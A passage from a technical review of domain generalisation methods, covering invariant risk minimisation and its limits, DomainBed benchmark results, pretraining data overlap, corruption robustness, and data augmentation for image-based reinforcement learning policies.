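IRM avoids the problem of unequal label rates but can still fail when the domains do not vary enough. In the carcinogen example, the rule ½ dose + ½ marker is the best rule at both hospitals, so its IRM penalty is zero. Its error variance is 0.5, compared with 1 for the dose alone, so IRM chooses it, as ERM does. V-REx also chooses it, because its error is the same at both hospitals. At a new hospital where the marker's noise has variance 9, the rule's error variance rises to 2.5, while the dose rule's stays at 1. ICP drops the marker because it keeps only the variables that all accepted sets share, whereas IRM chooses the most accurate rule with zero penalty.

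Adding the new hospital to the training data would solve the problem. The only linear rules with zero penalty at each of the three hospitals are the one that uses only the dose and the useless one that always predicts 0.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) work out how many domains IRM needs when every domain changes the misleading features. In their model, the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Some features have the same Gaussian distribution given the label in every domain. Another $d_e$ features, called environmental, have mean $y\mu_e$ given the label, where $\mu_e$ varies by domain. The input is a fixed, invertible function of all these features, and each domain has unlimited data.

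If that function and the encoder are linear, IRM's best solution excludes the environmental features only when there are more than $d_e$ training domains. This result also requires mild conditions, which rule out domains that happen to line up. If there are $d_e$ or fewer domains and their averages are linearly independent, some combination of environmental features follows the same rule in every training domain and lowers the training error.

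Suppose tint and slide thickness are the two environmental features, each with noise of variance 1. Their averages for tumours are (2, 1) at one hospital and (1, 2) at the other, with opposite signs for healthy tissue. Each feature alone needs a different rule at each hospital, but the sum averages 3 for tumours at both. The sign of the sum correctly labels about 98% of patches, whereas the sign of an invariant feature with mean ±1 and variance 1 correctly labels only 84%. At a new hospital where both correlations reverse, the sum is right about 2% of the time. A third training hospital with averages (2, 2) would reveal that the sum is not invariant, because it averages 4 there and needs a different rule.

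When the input is a nonlinear function of the features, even more than $d_e$ domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features near the training data and uses them, as ERM does, everywhere else. With 100 environmental dimensions, each with variance 1, this predictor can match the ideal invariant one on all but about four in a million training examples, so its IRM penalty is tiny. Examples typically lie about 10 units from their own domain's average. But if there are three training domains and a new domain's average is at least 44 units from each of theirs, the predictor behaves like ERM on all but about one in 7,000 of the new domain's examples. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

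The theorem shows that a small penalty does not guarantee invariance outside the training domains, though it does not show that training a network would find this predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar methods. They also note that if the training domains cover the possible new ones, ERM should do just as well.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* contains some evidence that IRM can help with fewer domains. In regression tests with ten-dimensional causes and effects and only three domains, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP, and its errors were often orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. The noise levels varied widely between those domains (0.2, 2 and 5), so the tests do not contradict a threshold derived for a different model. They do show that the differences between domains matter as much as the number of domains.

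### Invariances that only some domains share

Adding training domains can also force an encoder to discard useful features. Suppose the scanners at hospitals A and B are sharp enough to show a fine texture that reveals tumour, while the scanners at C and D blur it. An encoder whose features must have the same distribution given the label at all four hospitals has to discard the texture.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves that when such matching is exact, adding a training domain can never increase the information that the best representation carries about the label. In the paper's experiments with a fixed training budget, adding domains first raised accuracy on the new domain and then lowered it. The theorem does not show whether the lost information was useful, since removing a misleading tint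 also reduces information about the label. The fixed budget may also have contributed to the decline in accuracy by leaving less training for each domain.

The proposed remedy is a mixture of experts. For each image, a router assigns weights to several small networks, the experts, and the model combines their features using these weights. Each expert matches features given the label, mainly between the domains the router sends to it. Further penalties encourage confident routing, balanced use of the experts and differences between them. In the example, one expert could keep the texture for A and B while another handled C and D.

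The separation is only partial. For a given class, the weight on matching domain $i$ with domain $j$ is $\sigma(a\rho_i)\,\sigma(a\rho_j)$, where $\rho_i$ is the share of domain $i$'s images of that class that go to the expert, $a$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Since $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, two domains that send no images of that class to the expert still have a weight of $\tfrac14$, when the weight is always below 1. The method also assumes that a new domain resembles one of the groups closely enough for the router to choose suitable experts.

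Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study domains that differ in the best answer to the same input. Suppose one group of readers calls a sentence offensive 90% of the time and an equally large group does so 20% of the time. A classifier that ignores the group predicts "offensive" and is wrong 45% of the time, while one that is given the group is wrong 15% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a gap arises whenever the best predictions for different domains are confident and disagree, and they give the predictor a description of the domain, such as a reader's age. If one classifier is best in every domain, the description doesn't help, which they suggest is one reason ERM is hard to beat on standard image benchmarks.

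Other work compares the domains' gradients, the directions in which each domain's error would change the model. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look for updates that suit every domain while staying close to ERM's update. They find that earlier gradient matching methods can make the updates swing between domains. Their bound on the error assumes that the new domain lies in the convex hull of the training distributions, so it doesn't cover extrapolation.

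### Comparison with interpolation

The table sets these methods beside the ones that mix or alter training data.

| Method | What the developer must know or assume | Domain labels | Training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Blended inputs deserve blended labels | Not needed | One or more |
| LISA | The labelled domains capture the spurious feature | Needed if the spurious correlation is strong | At least two for mixing across domains |
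| Style mixing | Domains differ only in appearance | Optional | One or more, if styles vary |
| Targeted augmentation | Which features mislead | Needed for some tasks | One or more, but at least 29 for its guarantee |
| ICP | The candidate causes, and that no domain changes the outcome's mechanism | Needed | At least two |
| IRM and V-REx | Some useful rule is the same everywhere, with equal errors for V-REx | Needed | More than the number of misleading dimensions in the linear model |
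| CORAL and DANN | Matched features can still predict the label, which requires similar label rates | Needed | At least two |

Statistical inference doesn't require the developer to know which feature is misleading, but the feature must vary across the training domains. If the training images come from three hospitals, a developer who knows that stain is misleading can generate thousands of stains, whereas IRM has only three to compare. But if the developer doesn't know that scanner sharpness is also misleading, stain augmentation won't stop the model from relying on it, while comparing the hospitals might.

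ICP can use coarse domain labels. Merging two hospitals into one domain makes causes harder to find, but ICP's guarantee still holds. A developer can even split a single dataset by a variable that the outcome does not affect, such as year of birth, but splitting by the outcome or its effects can destroy the invariance. LISA needs more specific labels, because mixing examples across hospitals does not remove a spurious feature that is equally common in all of them.

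False assumptions are easier to detect with some methods than with others. A person can look at a restyled image and see that the class has become unrecognisable, and mixing styles in the wrong layer visibly reduced accuracy on PACS. If label rates differ between the training domains, researchers can tell before training that CORAL and DANN may be unsuitable. ICP often returns no predictors when its assumptions fail. False assumptions are hardest to detect with IRM, because a model can have low training error and almost no penalty and still depend on the tint.

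Of these methods, only ICP gives a confidence level for its answer when data are limited, and that answer is about which variables are causes, not how accurate a model will be in a new domain. The theorems for IRM, LISA and targeted augmentation are about error, but they assume models of the data that real images may not follow. Augmentation also allows a narrower check without labels or a causal model. A developer can recolour any patch, including one from a new hospital, and see whether the prediction changes. This tests invariance to that colour change on that patch, whereas a small IRM penalty is evidence only about the training domains.

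## What results on unseen image domains show

Researchers estimate how accurate a model will be in a new domain by leaving out one of the domains they have, training on the rest, and testing on the one left out. They repeat this for each domain and average the results, as in the PACS tests of MixStyle.

Every method also has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Developers normally pick the settings that work best on held-back data resembling the test data, which domain generalisation rules out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Their test suite, DomainBed, compares algorithms on seven image datasets under three rules:

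- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy there. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation hides each training domain in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the settings with the best average on the hidden domains. It assumes that all domains are random draws from one family.
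- Oracle selection picks the settings that do best on held-back images from the test domain. This breaks the rules of domain generalisation, but it shows how much better selection could raise the scores.

For each algorithm and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total, so their standard errors include variation from the random search for settings.

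### The DomainBed scores of 2020

The table gives accuracy on hidden domains under training-domain validation, with standard errors. VLCS consists of four collections of photographs.

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.9 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.5 |
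| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 86.0 ± 0.2 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 68.6 ± 0.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 47.9 ± 0.7 | 46.4 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 39.6 ± 0.1 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 41.8 ± 0.2 |
| Average | 67.0 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 67.2 |

ERM, mixup and CORAL finished within 0.2 points of each other. None of the other eight algorithms in the study beat ERM's average by more than a point under any selection rule. The choice of rule had a larger effect:

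| Selection rule | ERM | Mixup | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8 | 63.6 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

IRM ranked last of these four under the two legitimate rules and first under the oracle. The change came from the coloured digits, where IRM's score rose from 51.8% to 70.2%. When the domain with reversed colours is held out, relying on colour improves accuracy on the training domains, so validation on those domains doesn't select the settings at which IRM works. On the other six datasets, IRM's oracle average was 1.8 points below ERM's.

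Mixup and CORAL offer the closest comparison between interpolation and inference. DomainBed's version of mixup blends images from random pairs of domains, regardless of their labels. CORAL scored 2.2 points higher on DomainNet (about ten standard errors of the difference) and 1.7 higher on PACS (about three), while mixup scored 2.5 higher on TerraIncognita (about two). Under leave-one-domain-out validation, the PACS gap vanished and CORAL scored higher on TerraIncognita. Only the DomainNet gap persisted under all three model-selection rules, at between 1.8 and 2.5 points, and ERM also beat mixup on DomainNet under each rule.

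On every dataset except the digits, all the algorithms, including ERM, used random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey during training. The scores on those datasets therefore measure what mixup or CORAL adds to ordinary augmentation, which is itself "invariance through interpolation" in the loose sense of the phrase.

### Stronger baselines and newer benchmarks

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved the ERM baseline without adding an invariance penalty. It trains until accuracy on held-back training-domain images stops rising, then retrains with those images included. It also starts from better pretrained weights and averages the network's weights during training. On the five non-digit DomainBed datasets, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for ERM, 63.4% for mixup and 64.5% for CORAL. Removing weight averaging lowered accuracy by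 3.0 points, removing the better starting weights lowered it by 1.3, and leaving out the held-back images lowered it by 1.2. Each of these drops is larger than the 1.1-point gap between mixup and CORAL.

Mixup scores lower than ERM in this comparison only because of DomainNet. On the other four datasets, mixup averaged 69.5% and ERM 69.2%. ERM scored 44.0% on DomainNet here and 41.2% in the 2020 study, a gap larger than most of those between methods.

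Interpolation may still contribute to ERM++ through its starting weights. These come from AugMix, a training method that blends altered copies of an image and teaches the network to give the same output for the blends and the original. Starting from AugMix weights gave an average accuracy of 68.4% on unseen domains, compared with 66.6% for the standard weights. Another set of weights beat AugMix's on ImageNet but averaged only 62.3% on unseen domains, so higher ImageNet accuracy does not guarantee better results there.

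Inference can also add a little to a stronger baseline. SWAD, another weight-averaging method, scored 66.9% alone and 67.3% with CORAL.

Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar benchmark on models that combine video, sound, text or machine vibrations. They trained 7,402 networks, selected settings on the training domains, and compared ERM with eight specialised methods, none of which mixes training examples. One of the eight, JAT, uses gradient reversal to make features invariant, as DANN does. The last column gives the score of a model trained on the test domain itself.

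| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

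Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is true of the sentiment task, but on motor faults the best method gained 8 points. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks, and the best method on kitchen actions came last on motor faults. JAT was more accurate than ERM on all four tasks, but by a point or less on three. DANN scored below ERM on average in DomainBed, so matching features seems to help more on some kinds of data than on others.

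Newer inference methods also impose a weaker condition than CORAL does. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, Chen and Seghouane (2026) look for one set of axes along which the features are uncorrelated in every training domain, but allow the variances along those axes to differ between domains. The two hospitals whose features had covariances of 0.5 and −0.5 meet this condition, because the sum and the difference of the two features are uncorrelated at both, whereas CORAL would penalise these features. Chen and Seghouane describe their accuracy on four DomainBed datasets as competitive.

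These image benchmarks give no general reason to prefer plain mixup to CORAL or IRM, or any of them to well-tuned ERM. That may partly be because, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, one classifier can suit every domain in most of these datasets. The benchmarks also do not test interpolation when the developer knows which feature is misleading. The developer did know this with the hospital stains, and the gain there was far larger than any in the DomainBed tables.

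### What pretraining has already covered

Most current methods start from a model pretrained on images from the web, which may include the supposedly unseen domain. Teterwak and colleagues searched for copies of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. They inspected 200 images from each dataset by hand. The table shows the share of these with a near-exact copy, and CLIP's accuracy before and after fine-tuning with the ERM++ recipe.

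| Dataset | Copies found | CLIP without fine-tuning | CLIP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Office-Home | 8% | 82.3% | 85.9% |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 57.7% | 61.1% |
| VLCS | 0% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 0% | 23.1% | 59.5% |
| FMoW | 0% | 19.7% | 48.2% |
| Tumour patches | 0% | 55.3% | 93.7% |

On PACS, fine-tuning on three domains added 0.1 points, so a score of 96% provides almost no information about the invariance learned from those domains. On tumour patches, CLIP began near the 50% expected from guessing and learned the task through fine-tuning. The VLCS row shows that a model can do well without copies of the test images, probably because web data contain many similar photographs.

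Removing duplicate images from a training set does not make a domain unseen. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. In a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, it found at least 16 million renditions, 7.9% of the images. An earlier study had removed the images most similar to standard test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. When they trained CLIP on 57 million photographs alone, it performed noticeably worse on renditions, so much of the original CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings had come from drawings in its training data.

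Coverage also depends on what a model learned from the images it saw. Before fine-tuning CLIP, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues measured how closely its features for each image matched its features for the correct text label, such as "a photo of a dog" (*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, 2024). After fine-tuning on other domains, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and could be almost zero on the worst-matched. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted accuracy much less well.

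They used this score to split the images in five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched groups. On the well-matched images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain. Every method they evaluated did badly on the poorly matched images, where a recent method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. Some of those images may simply be hard to recognise, but the results still show that high benchmark averages depend heavily on what the model could do before fine-tuning.

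### A harder protocol

The test domains may also be too close to the training domains. *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the domains of standard benchmarks using a network that scores how unfamiliar an input is. Domains from the same benchmark clustered together, so holding one out for testing leaves similar domains in the training data.

An alternative protocol fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on 33 other datasets. Each dataset's distance from ImageNet is the average of two scores, one for how unfamiliar its images are and one for how unfamiliar its class names are. Fine-tuning helped less as this distance grew, and eventually did harm (a correlation of −0.76). The correlation was only −0.10 for the image score alone, compared with −0.61 for the class-name score. The protocol therefore tests new classes at least as much as new visual domains.

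Son and colleagues also made CLIP partly forget DomainNet, to approximate a model that had not seen the test domains. They trained its encoder until a classifier could not easily distinguish DomainNet images from random noise. They also trained on 595,000 captioned images during this process to preserve CLIP's other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure removed more than knowledge of DomainNet.

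The next table gives average accuracy on the 33 datasets, starting from this altered model.

| Method | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet and captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6% | 52.1% |

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 45.5%. DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in both columns, and Son and colleagues suggest that forcing the whole encoder to be invariant makes it lose useful features. Their method, CLIP-DCA, adds a separate output that learns to recognise style from 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. It then penalises correlation between the style output and the features used for classification. The encoder keeps information about the domain, and only the classification features should lose it.

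CLIP-DCA combines a wider range of training data with statistical inference. Adding the generated styles without the correlation penalty raised the average by only 0.1 points, and the penalty added another 1.7. But the generated images had no class labels, so they could not work as ordinary augmentation. More data also helped about as much as the method did: adding the captioned images alone raised the score of ordinary fine-tuning by 5.4 points.

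### Augmentations and the corruptions they resemble

Benchmark scores don't show whether a network that has learned to ignore one change will ignore a different one. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this with artificial damage to images, such as noise, blur and fog. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple image changes, then measured each network's error on 15 kinds of corruption.

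They describe a transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in a pretrained network's features. The distance from a set of augmentations $A$ to a corruption $C$ is then

$$d(A,C)=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

the gap between the average corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, smaller distances went with lower errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The resemblance could be indirect. Overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and training on such overlays reduced errors on blurred images.

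The formula uses the closest augmentation because a few relevant examples are enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of noise and blur, the error on noisy images stayed low until the share of noise in training was almost zero. This supports broad augmentation, because adding irrelevant changes does little harm as long as some relevant ones remain.

The researchers then built 30 new corruptions and kept ten that were unlike the standard ones but about as hard as them for an ordinary network. The table gives error rates on ImageNet.

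| Training | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Images restyled as paintings | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patches of random noise | 49.3% | 56.6% |

AugMix and noise patches each reduced error on the standard corruptions by about 9 points. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix reduced it by 5.3 points and noise patches by 1.1. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which was below a point. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the dissimilar corruptions, so those corruptions were not simply harder.

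Restyling lost two-thirds of its benefit on the new set, although paintings do not look like any of the corruptions. The distance measure does not explain this loss. Mintun and colleagues suggest that restyling mainly helps against fine-grained distortions, which are less common in the new set.

*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical example of the same limit in contrastive learning, which pulls altered copies of an input together in feature space. With weak augmentation, an encoder can meet this objective perfectly on one domain while a classifier built on it gets every example in another domain wrong. Stronger augmentation that connects the domains raises accuracy on the second domain to 100%. The limit also seems to apply at scale, since training the photographs-only version of CLIP on 57 million varied photographs did not fully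 prepare it for drawings.

### From common classes to rare ones

Invariance can also fail to spread from one class to another within the training data. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They made three versions of the data, each with a different kind of random change to the characters: rotation, background brightness, or stroke thickness. The largest class had 4,828 images and the smallest had 5. They ran the experiment with 30 random assignments of class sizes to characters, so that no character was always rare.

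They measured invariance by altering a test image $x$ again to get $x'$ and comparing the predicted class probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\hat P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\big].$$

This measure is zero if the alteration never changes the prediction, and for all three alterations it rose as classes became smaller. A network that was invariant to rotation for common characters was not invariant to it for rare ones, although rotation works the same way in both. Showing rare classes more often reduced the problem but did not remove it, because repeating five images adds no new angles. The pattern also appeared when every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of altered versions varied.

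As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues train an image generator to reproduce the alterations without giving it class labels, then use it to alter images from the rare classes. On German traffic signs, this raised accuracy, averaged equally across classes, from 64.5% to 75.2%. With a loss function designed for rare classes, the gain was smaller, from 77.3% to 81.4%. The generator did not improve results on a collection of 8,142 species, perhaps because it could not preserve the fine differences between them. On one set of small photographs, standard random augmentation did better than the generator under the ordinary loss (45.5% compared with 42.7%).

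The choice of mixing partner matters for the same reason. If every image of a rare tumour comes from one hospital, LISA cannot pair those images with images of the same tumour from another hospital. CORAL can match the hospitals' overall features without ensuring that the rare tumour's features would stay the same at other hospitals. Style mixing can at least give the rare tumour another hospital's stain, because the image supplying the style can be of any class.

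## Augmentation and mixing in control policies

A policy's mistakes compound, so even a low error rate can make a control task fail. If a policy has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one harmful action in a 500-step episode is $1-0.99^{500}\approx99.3\%$. A robot can recover from many mistakes, but a policy that is right on 99% of single images may still fail at most of its tasks.

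Control also lacks the fixed labels that mixup and style mixing rely on. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. Many image-based versions learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted return after action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is usually the last few camera frames. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

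$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a'),$$

where $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the same network. Most of the target is therefore the network's own estimate.

*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces much of the instability of augmented training to this target. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and the next state is worth 50, but the network still reacts to colour. If random recolouring makes it estimate 40 or 60 equally often, the target for the same step jumps between 40.6 and 60.4. These errors also don't average out, because the target uses the highest estimate across actions. If two actions are both worth 50 and each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 55. The inflated value then enters the target for the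 preceding state.

Hansen and colleagues also describe over-regularisation, in which large numbers of altered images can dominate the updates before the network has learned the task. Learning a task is hard even in the training environment.

An augmentation $t$ is safe only if it leaves the value of every action unchanged, so that $Q(s,a)=Q(t(s),a)$. *rQdia* (2025) gives a simple example of a violation, in which a policy earns its reward by moving right and rotating the image may not preserve that reward.

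### From random shifts to stable targets

DrQ, the method of *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), uses a very mild augmentation. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) describes it for the successor, DrQ-v2: each side of an 84 × 84 image is padded by 4 pixels, repeating the edge, and a random 84 × 84 window is cut out. This shifts the image by up to 4 pixels horizontally and vertically, giving 81 possible positions. DrQ can also average the target over $K$ shifted copies of the next image and train the prediction on $M$ copies of the current one. If the errors on different copies are independent, averaging over two copies halves the variance of the target.

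Random shifts may help control policies mainly by stabilising early learning, rather than by teaching invariance to position. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the camera in the standard test tasks follows the simulated body, so invariance to shifts has little obvious use. When the researchers switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps on a running task, DrQ-v2 did slightly better than with shifts throughout. Without any shifts, it failed to make consistent progress. On that task, the shifts helped mainly early in training, so a higher return after augmentation is not by itself evidence of invariance.

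Stronger augmentations do target new surroundings. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), which introduces a method called SODA, blends an observation $o$ with an unrelated image $\varepsilon$:

$$t(o)=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,\varepsilon.$$

SODA averages an observation with an unrelated image, as mixup does, but does not mix labels because the unrelated image has no action or reward. It also uses random convolution, which changes an image's colours and textures by applying a filter with random weights. To keep this variation out of policy training, SODA trains the policy on ordinary images and uses a separate loss to pull the features of an altered image towards those of the original. In the terms used for classifiers, it seeks invariance of each image's features.

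Hansen and colleagues' method, SVEA, uses the altered images in value learning but keeps them out of the target. It computes $y$ from the unaltered next image and minimises

$$a_1\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2+a_2\big(Q(t(s),a)-y\big)^2,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are fixed weights. In the example with recolouring, the network's estimates for the original and recoloured current images both move towards 50.5, and the target no longer jumps. The policy itself trains only on unaltered images. It shares the encoder with the value function and so acquires invariance indirectly. Hansen and colleagues report much more stable training under strong augmentation, and performance in unfamiliar surroundings that was competitive with or better than that of earlier methods on every task they tried.

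Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found that this indirect route was not enough, as policies trained with SVEA still chose noticeably different actions when the surroundings changed. Their method penalises the difference between the action probabilities for an image and its altered copy, and trains the value function to depend on the same relevant pixels in both. They report average gains over earlier methods of 14% with difficult video backgrounds and 69% on a driving test, though these come from the whole method and not from the penalty on actions alone.

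### Mixing observations and varying the simulator

*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2020) applies mixup more fully to control policies. Its method, mixreg, blends both the observations and the training signals from different training environments. Actions such as "jump" and "run left" can't be averaged, so mixreg keeps the action from the observation with the larger mixing weight.

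Suppose $\lambda=0.7$. In the first frame the policy jumped, with an advantage of 2, meaning the jump turned out 2 points better than expected. In the second frame it ran left, with an advantage of −1. Then mixreg trains on the blended frame with the action "jump" and an advantage of $0.7\times2+0.3\times(-1)=1.1$.

For value learning, mixreg blends the value estimates of the two next states and then takes the best action:

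$$\tilde r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[\lambda Q(s'_i,a')+(1-\lambda)Q(s'_j,a')\big].$$

This differs from the average of the two original targets. Suppose moving left is worth 10 and moving right 0 in one next state, and the reverse holds in the other. In an equal blend, both actions are worth 5, whereas each state alone would have contributed 10 to its target. The blended target is lower because the policy must choose one action for both states.

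Wang, Kang and colleagues tested mixreg on Procgen, a set of computer games with automatically generated levels. They trained on 500 levels of each of six games, tested on new levels, and averaged three runs. mixreg clearly outperformed ordinary training. Cropping, random convolution and cutting out patches did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than no augmentation. In some games, blending the observations without the signals brought no gain. They chose those six games because performance differed greatly between training levels and new levels, so the benefit may well be smaller elsewhere.

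Domain randomisation varies the simulator instead of the finished image, and can change physical properties as well as lighting and textures. Hansen and colleagues cite an early success in which a network trained on randomised simulated scenes located real objects more accurately. Because the simulator stores the true state, it can also move the camera and still supply the correct reward, which recolouring an image cannot do.

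Augmentation and mixing, like every method that widens the training data, are limited by the variations they cover. In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) compare very large robot datasets to domain randomisation at scale and doubt that either can include every relevant variation. They cite evidence that strong image classifiers lost up to 30% in accuracy on familiar objects in unusual poses.

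### Newer ways to learn from altered images

Recent methods are designed to make a policy depend less on the choice of augmentation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, observe that how well a single-augmentation method generalises depends on the augmentation, so they choose randomly between image blending and random convolution. They also split the features into content and style, and require the content features and the action to predict the next content features. They intend this to remove visible but irrelevant content, such as the controlled body's shadow. But a shadow moves predictably with the body, so the prediction requirement alone may not remove it.

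Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, use a small network to mask the irrelevant pixels of a colour image. The network computes the mask from a depth image, which records distances rather than colours, so recolouring the scene does not change the mask. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm without further training. The method needs a depth sensor, and a depth image still changes when the camera moves.

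Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, study policies that plan by predicting the future. The encoder turns an image into features $z_t$, and a dynamics model $d$ predicts the next features from the current ones and an action:

$$\hat z_{t+1}=d(z_t,a_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+2}=d(\hat z_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\ \dots$$

An unfamiliar background shifts $z_t$, and each later prediction builds on the resulting error. If the dynamics model enlarges errors by 20% per step, the initial error is about six times as large after ten steps, whereas if it shrinks them by 20% per step, about a tenth remains. Making the encoder less sensitive to the background reduces the initial error, but the dynamics model determines whether that error grows.

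VIGOR trains both parts. Half of each batch gets only a small random shift, and the other half also gets blended with an unrelated image. One loss requires the predictions that start from these mixed views to match the features of later, mildly shifted images:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\lVert \hat z_{t+h}-z^{\text{mild}}_{t+h}\big\rVert^2.$$

A second loss, adapted from SODA, keeps the encoder's features for the two versions of an image close together.

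Park and colleagues trained every policy on clean scenes and tested it under seven kinds of visual change, with ten training runs per method. Tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite require moving simulated bodies, and those in Robosuite require controlling robot arms. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 predict future states, and SRM alters the frequencies in training images.

| Method | Return on Control Suite | Return on Robosuite |
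|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |

VIGOR outscores SRM by 43.6% on average on the arm tasks, but most of that lead comes from the highest-scoring runs. In the middle half of the results, VIGOR averages 58.7 and SRM averages 50.5, and their confidence intervals overlap.

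Experiments that removed one loss at a time support the account of growing errors, at least for robot arms. On two arm tasks, removing the prediction loss cut the return to 46% of the full method's, while removing the encoder loss cut it to 88%. On two Control Suite tasks, the figures were 89% and 93%. The comparison between methods is less clear, because DreamerV3 predicts ahead and still beat DrQ-v2 on both benchmarks. Planning with predictions therefore does not always make a policy more fragile.

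Park and colleagues call VIGOR's robustness independent of the augmentation, because VIGOR kept high returns on three tasks when random convolution or frequency masking replaced the blended images. But all of these augmentations change appearance, and camera rotation remained difficult for VIGOR.

### Appearance and geometry in robot policies

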